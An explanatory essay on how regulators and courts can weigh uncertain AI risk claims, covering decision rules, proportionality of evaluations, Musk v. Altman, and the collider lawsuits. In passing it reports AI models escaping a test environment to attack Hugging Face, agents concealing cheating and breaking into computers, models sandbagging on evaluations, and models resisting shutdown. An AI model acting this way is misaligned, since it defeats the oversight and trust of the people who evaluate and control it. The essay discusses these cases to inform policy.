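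## Choosing a response that fits the evidence

A claim's grade doesn't determine what an official should do about it. The claim that AI has greatly increased the discovery of software flaws is supported, but limiting the use of AI to find flaws would be a poor response because it would also stop companies from finding and fixing flaws in their own products before criminals attack them. The claim that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade is speculative, but it may still justify requiring developers to report any model that resists being shut down. Ziosi and colleagues explain that in standard risk management, analysts estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, and someone then decides, as a separate step, whether the risk is acceptable.

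The decision also depends on how bad the harm would be, what drawbacks the measure would have, and whether anyone could undo either choice. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, and a regulator can delay it for three months. A needless delay would deprive the public of three months of use, but nobody could take back a dangerous release. If nobody plans to test the model, the regulator will know no more in three months than it does today, so the delay is most useful when new evidence is expected.

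Restrictions can do permanent harm too. A regulator that delays a diagnostic tool can approve it later, but that will not help patients who died in the meantime. A licensing scheme meant to be temporary may also acquire staff and supporters who keep it going.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report* attributes its "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, to AI capabilities changing faster than people can collect and assess evidence about their effects. Even with better evidence, competition would still reward companies for releasing products quickly, and much of the harm from an accident would still fall on other people.

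Several developers faced this dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, which ran that summer, then found no significant benefit from AI. The safeguards are still defensible, because the trial could easily have missed a real effect and the companies could relax them later. A ban on the models would have been much harder to defend on the same evidence.

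*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. It still defers addressing some risks until more is known about the capabilities behind them, on the expectation that safety research will reveal those dangers in time. That expectation is the weak point, because a company can miss even a danger that is already present. OpenAI took a week to learn that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

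In July 2025, twenty scholars argued for evidence-based AI policy in the journal *Science*. The lead author, Rishi Bommasani, explains in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that policy should reflect scientific understanding and also speed up the production of evidence, so that a lack of it doesn't paralyse governments. A 2024 version put more weight on restraint, saying that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

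*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that industries have used high standards of evidence to delay regulation. It quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". It places these statements alongside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress criticised a Californian AI bill for its emphasis on "hypothetical risks".

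They also argue that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the faults but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. At 95 percent confidence, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28 percent.

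The comparison with tobacco is strong in that AI developers also hold much of the evidence about their own products. It is weak on evidence of harm, because by 1965 researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer in large studies of people who had already fallen ill, and nobody can study the victims of an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened. Similar wording also doesn't prove similar motives, since people can ask for evidence sincerely. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 2024 version's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. The authors later added a note that some affiliations were missing, and the version in *Science* lists a number of them.

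The most useful part of the critique is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

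Casper and colleagues set out 15 regulatory goals, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, written shutdown procedures, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of incidents. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of these goals and the United States had fully adopted one. No country in their comparison had adopted the goal of letting courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. Without a duty to keep such records, a company has a reason not to write dangers down. They quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design fault could later help someone sue the firm.

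Casper and colleagues describe the burden as light because leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require. That description fits registration, but an independent assessment can cost millions of dollars, and an agency needs staff who can understand the results. Critics also fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information these rules produce persuaded policymakers, and that evidence is supposed to inform policy.

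The two groups agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani also wants developers to disclose how they reduce risks, outside testers to examine models before release, and the law to protect researchers who test models in good faith. He acknowledges that people have used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation. The groups still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what developers may build or release. Science alone can't settle that, because the answer depends on whether people would rather risk unnecessary restrictions or preventable harm.

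### Deciding without reliable probabilities

The most familiar decision rule is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. This doesn't always require exact probabilities. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagines a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is worth adopting even if its benefits are at the bottom of that range. By the same reasoning, a government shouldn't ban a technology that costs society $500 million and brings at least $600 million in benefits.

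The method fails when the range runs from well below the cost to well above it. Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't help, because the answer depends on how someone lists the possibilities. Listing "catastrophe or no catastrophe" gives catastrophe a probability of one half, while listing "extinction, a lesser catastrophe or neither" gives it two thirds. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that officials may not know whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies might prevent misuse, but it would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

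Precaution favours the option that people understand better. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) examines the argument that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that covers only the known risks will underestimate the drawbacks of the unfamiliar option. Suppose a new system is worth $4 million more than the old one, counting everything the regulator has thought of. The regulator gives unforeseen situations a weight of 10 percent and believes the old system would be at least $50 million better in them. That advantage counts for at least $5 million, which is more than the new system's $4 million, so the old system is the better choice. But someone has to choose the 10 percent and $50 million figures, and the argument weakens if surprises are often pleasant, as when a drug turns out to treat a second disease.

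Preparing for the worst case means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule philosophers call maximin. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will bring either $100 or getting shot, and option B either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, B is plainly better. Following John Rawls, Gardiner defends the rule when three conditions hold: people can't estimate the probabilities, they care little about the gains they would give up, and the worst outcome is unacceptable.

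The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the possible errors in deciding whether to sign a treaty halting work towards superintelligence. If governments wrongly refuse to sign, the result is human extinction. If they wrongly halt, they lose economic, scientific and medical benefits and may fall behind countries that ignore the treaty. A strict worst-case rule favours signing however large those benefits are, provided the treaty would work, because the worst case would remain possible if other countries carried on.

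Sunstein also points out that a society facing many possible catastrophes could spend everything on the first and have nothing left for a lesser disaster that is 90 percent likely. In his view, the rule makes most sense when one worst case is far worse than the other, the potential gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case doesn't cost too much. He thinks that no simple rule works in the hardest cases, but that strong protective measures are reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

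*Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) recommends a milder version that gives weight to both the best and the worst plausible case. Suppose a technology could bring $20 billion in benefits or do $10 billion in damage. An official who gives the worst case a weight of 60 percent gets a result of plus $2 billion (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10) and allows the technology. At 70 percent, the result is minus $1 billion, and the official blocks it. The weight expresses pessimism and doesn't come from data. Farber considers this an advantage because an elected official has to choose the weight openly instead of leaving the choice hidden in an expert's model.

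Resilience means preparing to limit the damage from whatever danger arrives, without having to predict which one it will be. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour this approach, sort the measures into four groups. They believe three of these would help whatever AI turns out to be: protecting institutions such as a free press, building expertise and transparency, and setting up practical defences such as early warning systems and incident reporting. The fourth group includes promoting competition and the open release of models. They admit that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but still recommend pursuing them cautiously for now.

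Farber describes a way to search for policies that work under different assumptions. Researchers at RAND use a computer model to test each policy against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, redesign it and repeat. For AI, the model of the future would be speculative, but it could still show that a policy works only if progress is slow.

Resilience is the easiest of these approaches to justify for harms that a society can survive. Hospitals that can work from paper records will cope better with a ransomware attack whether or not AI helped the attackers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends the approach to more diffuse harms. But resilience offers little protection against extinction, because no one would be left to recover. A government that takes the takeover claim seriously would also have to prevent the harm.

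### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows how high enough stakes can seem to justify anything. In the story, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal puts the chance of repayment at one in 10 quadrillion, so the expected repayment is 100 happy days. The money in the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over.

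Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, applies the same trick to extinction. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that buying him a pint will keep a vaccine factory running and save humanity from a plague. The descendant thinks the chance of this is one in a quadrillion. But with ten quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the pint would save ten lives on average. The stranger adds that every action has some tiny chance of causing extinction, even choosing where to buy groceries.

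This is a serious objection to some arguments about AI. A campaigner could use such arguments to defend any restriction, and a developer could use them to oppose one by claiming a tiny chance that it will delay technology that would save humanity from an asteroid.

One reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging is that most AI warnings don't depend on tiny probabilities. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes misapply the label to any case with high stakes, even when the probability isn't small. The forecasting tournament's median estimates of extinction by 2100, 0.38 and 3 percent, are far above one in a quadrillion. This reply answers the charge of mugging, but it doesn't show that the estimates are right, because they are only judgements.

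Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some limit. This can fail when small risks accumulate. If an agency ignores anything below 1 in 10,000, it will ignore 1,000 releases that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, though together they carry a risk of about 1 percent. A third reply is to cap how much any outcome can count. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) shows that combining a cap with adding up everyone's welfare can lead to choices that are worse for some people and better for nobody.

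Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpleasant consequences. Some theories recommend giving up a certain benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous one. Others permit passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The rest deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

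An official can work around this paradox, without solving it, by counting the size of a harm only once someone has produced checkable evidence for part of the path to it. Gardiner similarly would apply the worst-case rule only to "credible threats". The stranger in the pub has no evidence, but the takeover claim has some for its early steps, since AI agents have concealed cheating and broken into another company's computers. That evidence justifies looking further, but not every measure someone might propose.

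### Matching the response to the grade

A sensible default is to make the response more restrictive as the evidence improves, within the limits of the official's legal powers.

| Grade of the warning | Default response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative but not excluded | Reporting duties and independent testing | A developer must report any model that keeps running after an order to shut it down |
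| Partly supported | A rule that takes effect when a test finds a set capability | If a model doubles novices' success in a laboratory trial, the developer must check who its users are |
| Supported | Binding limits, if they do more good than harm | Platforms must remove sexual deepfakes when someone notifies them |

The duties in the top row help to move a claim up or down the table. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers said in early 2025 had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk in this sense, because research could show whether the danger is real. Research on AI may not give as clear an answer, but a government is unlikely to get any answer without collecting evidence.

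People who disagree about whether AI will gain a capability can still agree on a rule that takes effect only if it does. Someone who thinks AI will never help a novice make a virus loses little by accepting such a rule. The trigger must be set carefully because a model that detects a test may deliberately underperform. A regulator can set the trigger below the level of capability that would cause harm, and can treat an inconclusive test as a reason for safeguards, as several developers did in 2025.

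A speculative claim that a model is safe is no reason to drop a reporting duty, but a well-supported one may be a reason to lift a binding limit.

This default ordering suits gradual harms best. People who fear a sudden catastrophe will object that it is too slow, because someone may have stolen the model or published its weights by the time a test detects the capability. When the possible harm is irreversible and good evidence already supports part of the pathway, an official could respond one row further down the table, with a temporary hold that expires unless new evidence supports it.

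Narayanan and Kapoor would object to that exception because they think a guess about catastrophe can't justify restricting people's freedom. They add that licences for powerful AI would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread. Others will say that even the top row is too demanding, since anyone can invent a speculative danger and demand a report on it. Casper and colleagues avoid most of this problem by proposing duties that don't depend on a particular risk. One incident-reporting system can inform decisions about hacking, weapons and loss of control, so regulators don't have to add a reporting requirement for each new concern.

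### Suitable, necessary and balanced

Under EU law's test for whether a public measure goes too far, the measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this test to the evaluations that regulators can require of AI developers. Several of these researchers work at the European AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity.

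An evaluation is suitable if it gives the regulator enough information about the risk. It should reflect real conditions, detect changes in a model's ability, address the specific danger and follow sound measurement practice. A test that every new model passes is unsuitable because it can no longer detect improvement. An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome one would be as informative. The burden includes money, computing power and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model. An evaluation is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its value, given the model's risk and the developer's size.

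Mougan and colleagues compare three tests of whether AI can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap, but it shows the model the section of code that contains the flaw, so a failure is informative but a success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to a security expert's real work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. A regulator could start with the cheapest test and require the others only if the results were worrying or unclear. This fits the precautionary principle, because testing continues until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate.

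The weakness of this approach is that a low score on a cheap test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. A model that deliberately underperformed, or lacked the right tools, could score low on the screening test and never be given the harder ones. A regulator could guard against this by running the full evaluation on a few randomly chosen reassuring cases. Mougan and colleagues also accept that there is no settled way to measure how informative an evaluation is, so the final balance remains a judgement.

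### A worked example

Suppose that evaluating a model and fixing the problems found costs $5 million and halves the risk of a harm that would cost $10 billion. The fixes are included because testing alone doesn't make a model safer. The measure breaks even when the probability of the harm is C / (r × H), where C is the cost of the measure, H is the cost of the harm, and r is the share of the risk that the measure removes. Here that is 5 million / (0.5 × 10 billion), or 0.1 percent.

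| Probability of the harm without the evaluation | Benefit of the evaluation | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.5 million | −$4.5 million |
| 0.1% | $5 million | $0 |
| 1% | $50 million | +$45 million |

If all the credible estimates are above 0.1 percent, the official should require the evaluation, and if they are all below it, the official should not. Nobody has to agree on the exact figure in either case. The official should scrutinize the other inputs as closely as the probability. The break-even point would rise to 1 percent either if the evaluation removed only 5 percent of the risk or if it delayed the product at a cost of another $45 million.

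The necessity test may also rule out an evaluation whose benefits exceed its cost. Suppose a $1 million evaluation would remove 40 percent of the risk and a $5 million evaluation would remove 50 percent. The extra $4 million breaks even only if the probability of harm is at least 0.4 percent.

The choice is hard when the probability could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 percent. Someone following a worst-case rule literally would reject the evaluation, because the worst outcome is a $10 billion disaster either way and the evaluation adds a $5 million cost. That is a good reason not to apply the rule literally to measures that reduce a risk without removing it.

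Comparing the possible mistakes is more useful. Requiring the evaluation wastes at most $4.5 million, while not requiring it forgoes as much as $45 million. Minimax regret, which *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* also considers, is the rule of choosing the option with the smaller maximum mistake. Under this rule, the official should require the evaluation. A weighted average leads to the same decision if the official gives the 1 percent estimate a weight of more than 1 in 11.

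Both methods depend heavily on the top of the range. If someone raises it to 10 percent, the largest possible mistake from not acting grows to $495 million. The official should therefore ask for evidence supporting the highest estimate and ask the developer for evidence supporting the lowest.

Before spending $5 million, the official could also order a screening test for, say, $100,000. If the model clearly failed even though testers had tried hard to help it succeed, the lower end of the range would be more likely, and the full evaluation might be unnecessary. If the test did not narrow the range, the official could require the full evaluation for two years, publish the findings, and let the requirement lapse unless they justified renewing it.

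## Presenting and contesting a risk claim in court

A regulator who receives a weak report on a danger can order a better one, but a judge only has to settle the parties' dispute and may never decide whether the danger is real. A well-supported risk claim can therefore fail in court if it has little to do with the dispute. It can also fail if the expert can't show how they reached it, or if it would frighten jurors more than inform them.

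In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help decide an issue in the case, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from a reliable method that the expert applied reliably. The judge checks this before the jury hears the expert. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested asking whether the theory is testable and peer-reviewed, how often the method is wrong, and whether the field accepts it. Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it tends to make jurors decide for an improper reason, such as fear.

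Courts also restrict hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof that what it says is true. If a party offers a newspaper article as proof of what it reports, the other side has no witness to cross-examine. A regulator can still read the article and investigate its claims.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. He later sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying its charitable mission for profit. The case was about that alleged betrayal, but AI's dangers came up because Musk said he had wanted a safer counterweight to Google.

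Musk's lawyers hired Stuart Russell as an expert on AI safety. OpenAI asked the court to exclude his testimony and called him a "doomer" in its motion. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the request in *Pretrial Order No. 2* on 25 March 2026. She found Russell, who had studied AI for nearly fifty years, qualified to testify, and then considered each of his four opinions separately.

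| Russell's opinion | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Admitted | It relates directly to Musk's theory of the case |
| Without more work on understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Admitted | It relates to Musk's theory, and Russell did not need to assess OpenAI's own safety practices |
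| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Admitted | Russell has long experience in the field and cited evidence of massive private investment |
| If people don't adequately address the risks, they could become catastrophic | Excluded | It relied on other people's extinction probabilities, and the prejudice outweighed the value |

The argument over catastrophe had started at a hearing on 13 March. According to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell put the risk at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, which is roughly 10 to 26 percent over the decade. The lawyer argued that the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors worry about their own families. Musk's lawyers answered that Russell cited industry leaders' estimates only to support the view that a risk existed, and that he did not adopt the figures as his own.

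That answer left nobody in court who could defend the estimates. An expert may use other people's work to form an opinion, but may not simply repeat what those people said. OpenAI could have asked Russell how the industry leaders reached their estimates, but he had not analysed them. Gonzalez Rogers also found the opinion unfairly prejudicial "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities".

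The judge's reasoning concerns only the probabilities, but she excluded the whole opinion, which contains no number as Russell summarised it. She could have removed the figures and let Russell say that neglected risks might become catastrophic. But Russell could already tell jurors about "substantial risks", so the excluded opinion would have done little more than alarm them.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not object to numbers merely because they were uncertain. Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, attributed 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions, a wide range in a case worth billions of dollars. She found that Wazzan had adequately explained the estimate, partly by citing Musk's share of the early funding, and wrote that the issue was not whether she agreed with it. OpenAI's lawyers could question Wazzan about every input.

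Her hearsay rulings also matter for AI cases. She excluded a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's removal from OpenAI and testimony that quoted it. But she allowed lawyers to question Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, about an Economist article on AI regulation that Toner had co-written. She also excluded posts in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he left. A lawyer who wanted to use Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic as proof of danger would probably have to call Coxon as a witness.

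### The trial and what it left open

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again on 30 April, before the jury came in. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that Molo told Judge Gonzalez Rogers that "we all could die because of AI" and that many experts agreed. She replied that Russell could testify to the risks she had found credible. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, but added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. She also found it ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field despite these risks.

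Russell, who charged $5,000 an hour according to AP, told the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who develop psychosis. He also said that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage over the rest. Musk told the jurors that AI "could also kill everyone". He could say this more easily than Russell because he was describing his own motives for starting OpenAI, which a witness can do, while Russell would have been giving a scientific opinion.

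The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, and the judge adopted it at once. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises, and the jury was not asked to decide whether AI is dangerous.

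In the pretrial order, Gonzalez Rogers ruled on which expert opinions the jury could hear, not on whether those opinions were correct. Developers would therefore be wrong to cite the order as a finding that extinction risk is low or unscientific, and campaigners would be wrong to cite the opinions she admitted as proof that AI is dangerous. The order also doesn't require other courts to exclude evidence of extinction risk, because trial judges have broad discretion over experts and one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind another.

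The result could differ if a family sued over a death that a model had helped to cause. The danger would then be the main issue, so evidence about it would matter more. The result could also differ if someone requested an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something), because judges usually decide these requests without a jury, which largely removes the risk of frightening jurors.

### The suits to stop the Large Hadron Collider

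Courts have faced claims before that a technology could destroy the world. In 2008, CERN, a European physics laboratory, was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together. A few critics feared it would create a tiny black hole that would grow until it swallowed the Earth.

A Swiss court dismissed one suit because CERN has immunity under a treaty. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in a brief email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the American agencies that had helped fund the project and demanded an environmental review. Judge Helen Gillmor accepted that scientists disagreed about the collider, but she dismissed the suit because American involvement did not amount to the "major federal action" that the environmental statute required (Cuniberti, 2008, *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*).

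The appeal failed on a different ground. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three Ninth Circuit judges held that "speculative fear of future harm" did not give Wagner the right to sue. They added that a win for Wagner would not have stopped the collider, because the United States was only an observer on CERN's council and nobody had properly served CERN. A lawyer who cites the decision against an AI claim ought to mention that it is unpublished and sets no precedent.

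German courts came closest to ruling on the danger itself. A woman asked the Federal Constitutional Court to make the German government intervene against CERN's atom smasher. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) held that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and that science must practically rule out a harm of apocalyptic size. She still lost, because her sources claimed only that nobody had disproved their theories, and the judges held that isolated warnings are not enough. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), they found that she could not give a "coherent account" of how the disaster would happen. In 2012 a higher administrative court in Münster rejected a further claim. Pappas, in *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, quotes an official statement that CERN's safety reports ruled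 out a hazard based on the current state of science.

The German judges addressed the danger by reviewing other people's assessments of it. No court held a trial in which physicists from both sides gave evidence and answered questions.

A claimant who feared an AI takeover might have a better chance under the German test. Many prominent researchers discuss the risk, so the warnings are not isolated, and AI agents have already taken some of the early steps. But the judges would ask whether the government had gathered the evidence and assessed it responsibly, without deciding which scientists are right.

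### Questions for a judge who can't follow the science

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson argues that the usual legal tools fail here. Nobody could test the critics' theory without running the collider they feared. He also gives little weight to general acceptance among physicists, because CERN claims that half the world's particle physicists use it for their research. He therefore wants judges to examine the people who made the safety assessment and the history of their argument, which judges can understand. He proposes four lines of inquiry, and the last column of the table applies each one to AI.

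| Question | What Johnson found at CERN | What to ask an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| How settled is the theory? | Physicists gave three safety arguments in nine years | Have your reasons for calling the model safe changed, and why? |
| Could the work contain mistakes? | The final argument used eight stars, and a single 2007 paper was the only cited source for five of them | Which one test does your conclusion depend on most? |
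| Does the group discourage doubt? | A senior physicist asked dissenters in his audience to raise their hands, and joked that he was holding a laser | What happened to employees who raised concerns? |
| Who has an interest in the answer? | All five members of the 2008 safety group worked in CERN's theory division | Who wrote the safety report, and who could veto it? |

Johnson's most striking evidence is that the safety argument kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. The argument in a 2003 report was that any black hole would evaporate, but a respected physicist later questioned the theory behind it. The 2008 argument was that black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still see.

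In a later chapter, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson adds that a judge should compare what experts say about safety with what they say elsewhere. CERN's chief science officer told a reporter that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small. The physicist Don Lincoln wrote that nobody knows how gravity works at the smallest scales, but called the collider's risk "precisely zero".

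Words such as "low" can also hide a judgement about which risks are worth taking. Physicists who assessed an earlier American collider calculated that, on one set of assumptions, the chance of catastrophe was less than 1 in 5,000, and called this a comfortable margin. After a critic pointed out problems in their analysis, they lowered the upper limit to 1 in 50,000 and stopped saying what risk would be acceptable. A lawyer could ask Anthropic which number it means by "low".

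A good objection to Johnson's approach is that a determined opponent could raise Johnson's questions about nearly anything, since almost every large project has insiders with careers at stake and some unsettled theory. Johnson himself warns that judges could become "marionettes" of frivolous objectors. His answer is to give more weight to doubts about new and fast-changing theories. This helps, but it doesn't tell a judge how much doubt is enough.

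A judge also can't determine whether a machine is dangerous from these questions alone. A biased safety report may be unreliable, but Johnson accepts that this doesn't make the machine dangerous.

A changed argument can be a good sign, because honest scientists drop reasons that fail. It is more worrying when the reasons keep changing but the conclusion stays the same. One of CERN's leading theorists called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion".

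The German judges would object that weighing scientific disputes is the government's job. Johnson replies that if courts refuse such cases, nobody outside a scientific community can challenge its consensus about the safety of its own work. This reply is stronger for AI in America, where Congress has not yet required a government assessment that a court could review.

Johnson's preliminary assessment looked "unpromising for CERN", though he did not say that the collider should be stopped. The collider then ran and found the Higgs boson, which physicists had sought for decades. This shows that a project can look bad on these questions and still turn out well, although it doesn't prove that switching the collider on was a reasonable risk.

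When an AI system already exists, a judge has the better option of having someone test it. Johnson's questions are most useful where testing can't settle the matter, as with the takeover claim or a developer's assurances about its next model.

### Suing over a harm that has not happened

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, the right to bring the case. This requires an injury, a link between the injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that winning would help remedy the injury. A future injury can count if it is imminent or if the risk of it is substantial.

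Statistics are often not enough to establish standing to sue. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected an environmental group's argument that it had standing because some of its many members would probably suffer harm. Suppose a group has 700,000 members and each faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm from an AI system. We would expect about 70 members to be harmed, but the group could still lose if it can't identify a specific member who faces a particular threat. Mank (2010) prefers a test that requires a "realistic threat" of harm.

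The US government also argued in the collider case that destroying the whole world was not an injury personal to the plaintiff, as Tan describes. This is the weaker argument, because the Supreme Court accepted in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that a widely shared harm can still count as an injury. But Massachusetts could show that it was already losing coastline to the sea, whereas someone who fears an AI takeover has no comparable loss to show.

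A hospital group would have a much better case. It could show that a model can break into software the hospitals use, that their network runs the vulnerable version, and that criminals have tried to get in. If a gang had already attacked, the hospitals could sue for damages, but to get an injunction they would still have to show a real threat of another attack.

To get a preliminary injunction, which stops an activity until trial, a plaintiff must usually show that irreparable harm is likely. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a possibility of such harm is not enough. This is a serious obstacle for plaintiffs whose argument rests on a small chance of an enormous loss.

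Johnson relies on an older case that seems more generous. In 1946 a railway asked a federal court to stop a Kentucky mine from removing the coal pillars that held up a mountain above its track. The trial judge refused, because a landslide would have to happen at exactly the wrong moment to kill anyone. The appeals court reversed that decision, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

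Read literally, those words would let a judge stop almost anything. But the trial judge had found that the ground would possibly, even probably, slip, so there was good evidence for the early steps toward harm. Only the last step, a slide that hit a passing train, was unlikely. A plaintiff in an AI case should likewise present direct evidence of the early steps, by showing that a model escapes its controls or breaks into a particular system.

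Causation is harder to prove for AI than for a mine. The developer will argue that a criminal chose to misuse the model, that a hospital failed to update its software, and that a rival's model might have done the same damage. But unlike the plaintiffs in Hawaii, someone who sues an American developer can name the company that controls the system, and a court can order that company to change it. The plaintiff should ask for an order that would reduce the risk even if rivals carry on, such as one to fix a known fault in the safeguards.

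State courts have their own rules on standing, and some are looser. A regulator or state attorney general authorized by statute to sue usually doesn't have to show a personal injury.

### What an expert report should contain

Federal rules require a paid expert's report to state every opinion and its basis, and to disclose the data considered, the expert's fee, and the expert's recent publications and testimony. A report on AI risk should disclose more than that.

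- **Connect each opinion to a disputed issue.** If the case is about a broken promise, explain how the danger bears on the promise.
- **Number the opinions and support them separately**, so that the judge can exclude one and keep the rest. This is how most of Russell's evidence survived.
- **Give only numbers that the expert will defend.** An expert who uses a survey should explain how the researchers ran it, why it deserves weight, and what the expert's own estimate is. If there is no good basis for a number, leave it out.
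- **Identify the model, the version and the safeguards**, and attach the test records so that the other side can repeat the work.
- **Deal with the best contrary evidence**, including studies that found no effect.
- **List earlier statements that seem inconsistent**, because the other side will find them.

The court might have been more likely to admit Russell's excluded opinion in a different form. An expert writing now could describe how OpenAI's models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, explain which faults allowed the attack, and say what a more capable model with the same faults could do to a hospital network. Russell could not have used this example, because the attack happened two months after the verdict. The expert would give no probability of extinction. In a dispute about a charity, a judge might still exclude even this version as a distraction.

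A developer's expert who calls a model safe should meet the same standard. A safety report would be much harder to attack if an independent team had tried hard to show that the model was dangerous. The physicist Francesco Calogero proposed a similar approach for colliders, with one team to analyse the risk objectively and another to argue that the experiment is dangerous.

### What cross-examination should test

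OpenAI challenged all four of Russell's opinions and succeeded against the one that relied on other people's figures. A lawyer opposing a risk claim should therefore start with any such figure and ask whose it is, how that person reached it, and whether the witness would give the same figure without having heard anyone else's. If the witness can't answer, the lawyer should ask the judge to exclude the figure, and should offer a narrower version of the opinion as a fallback.

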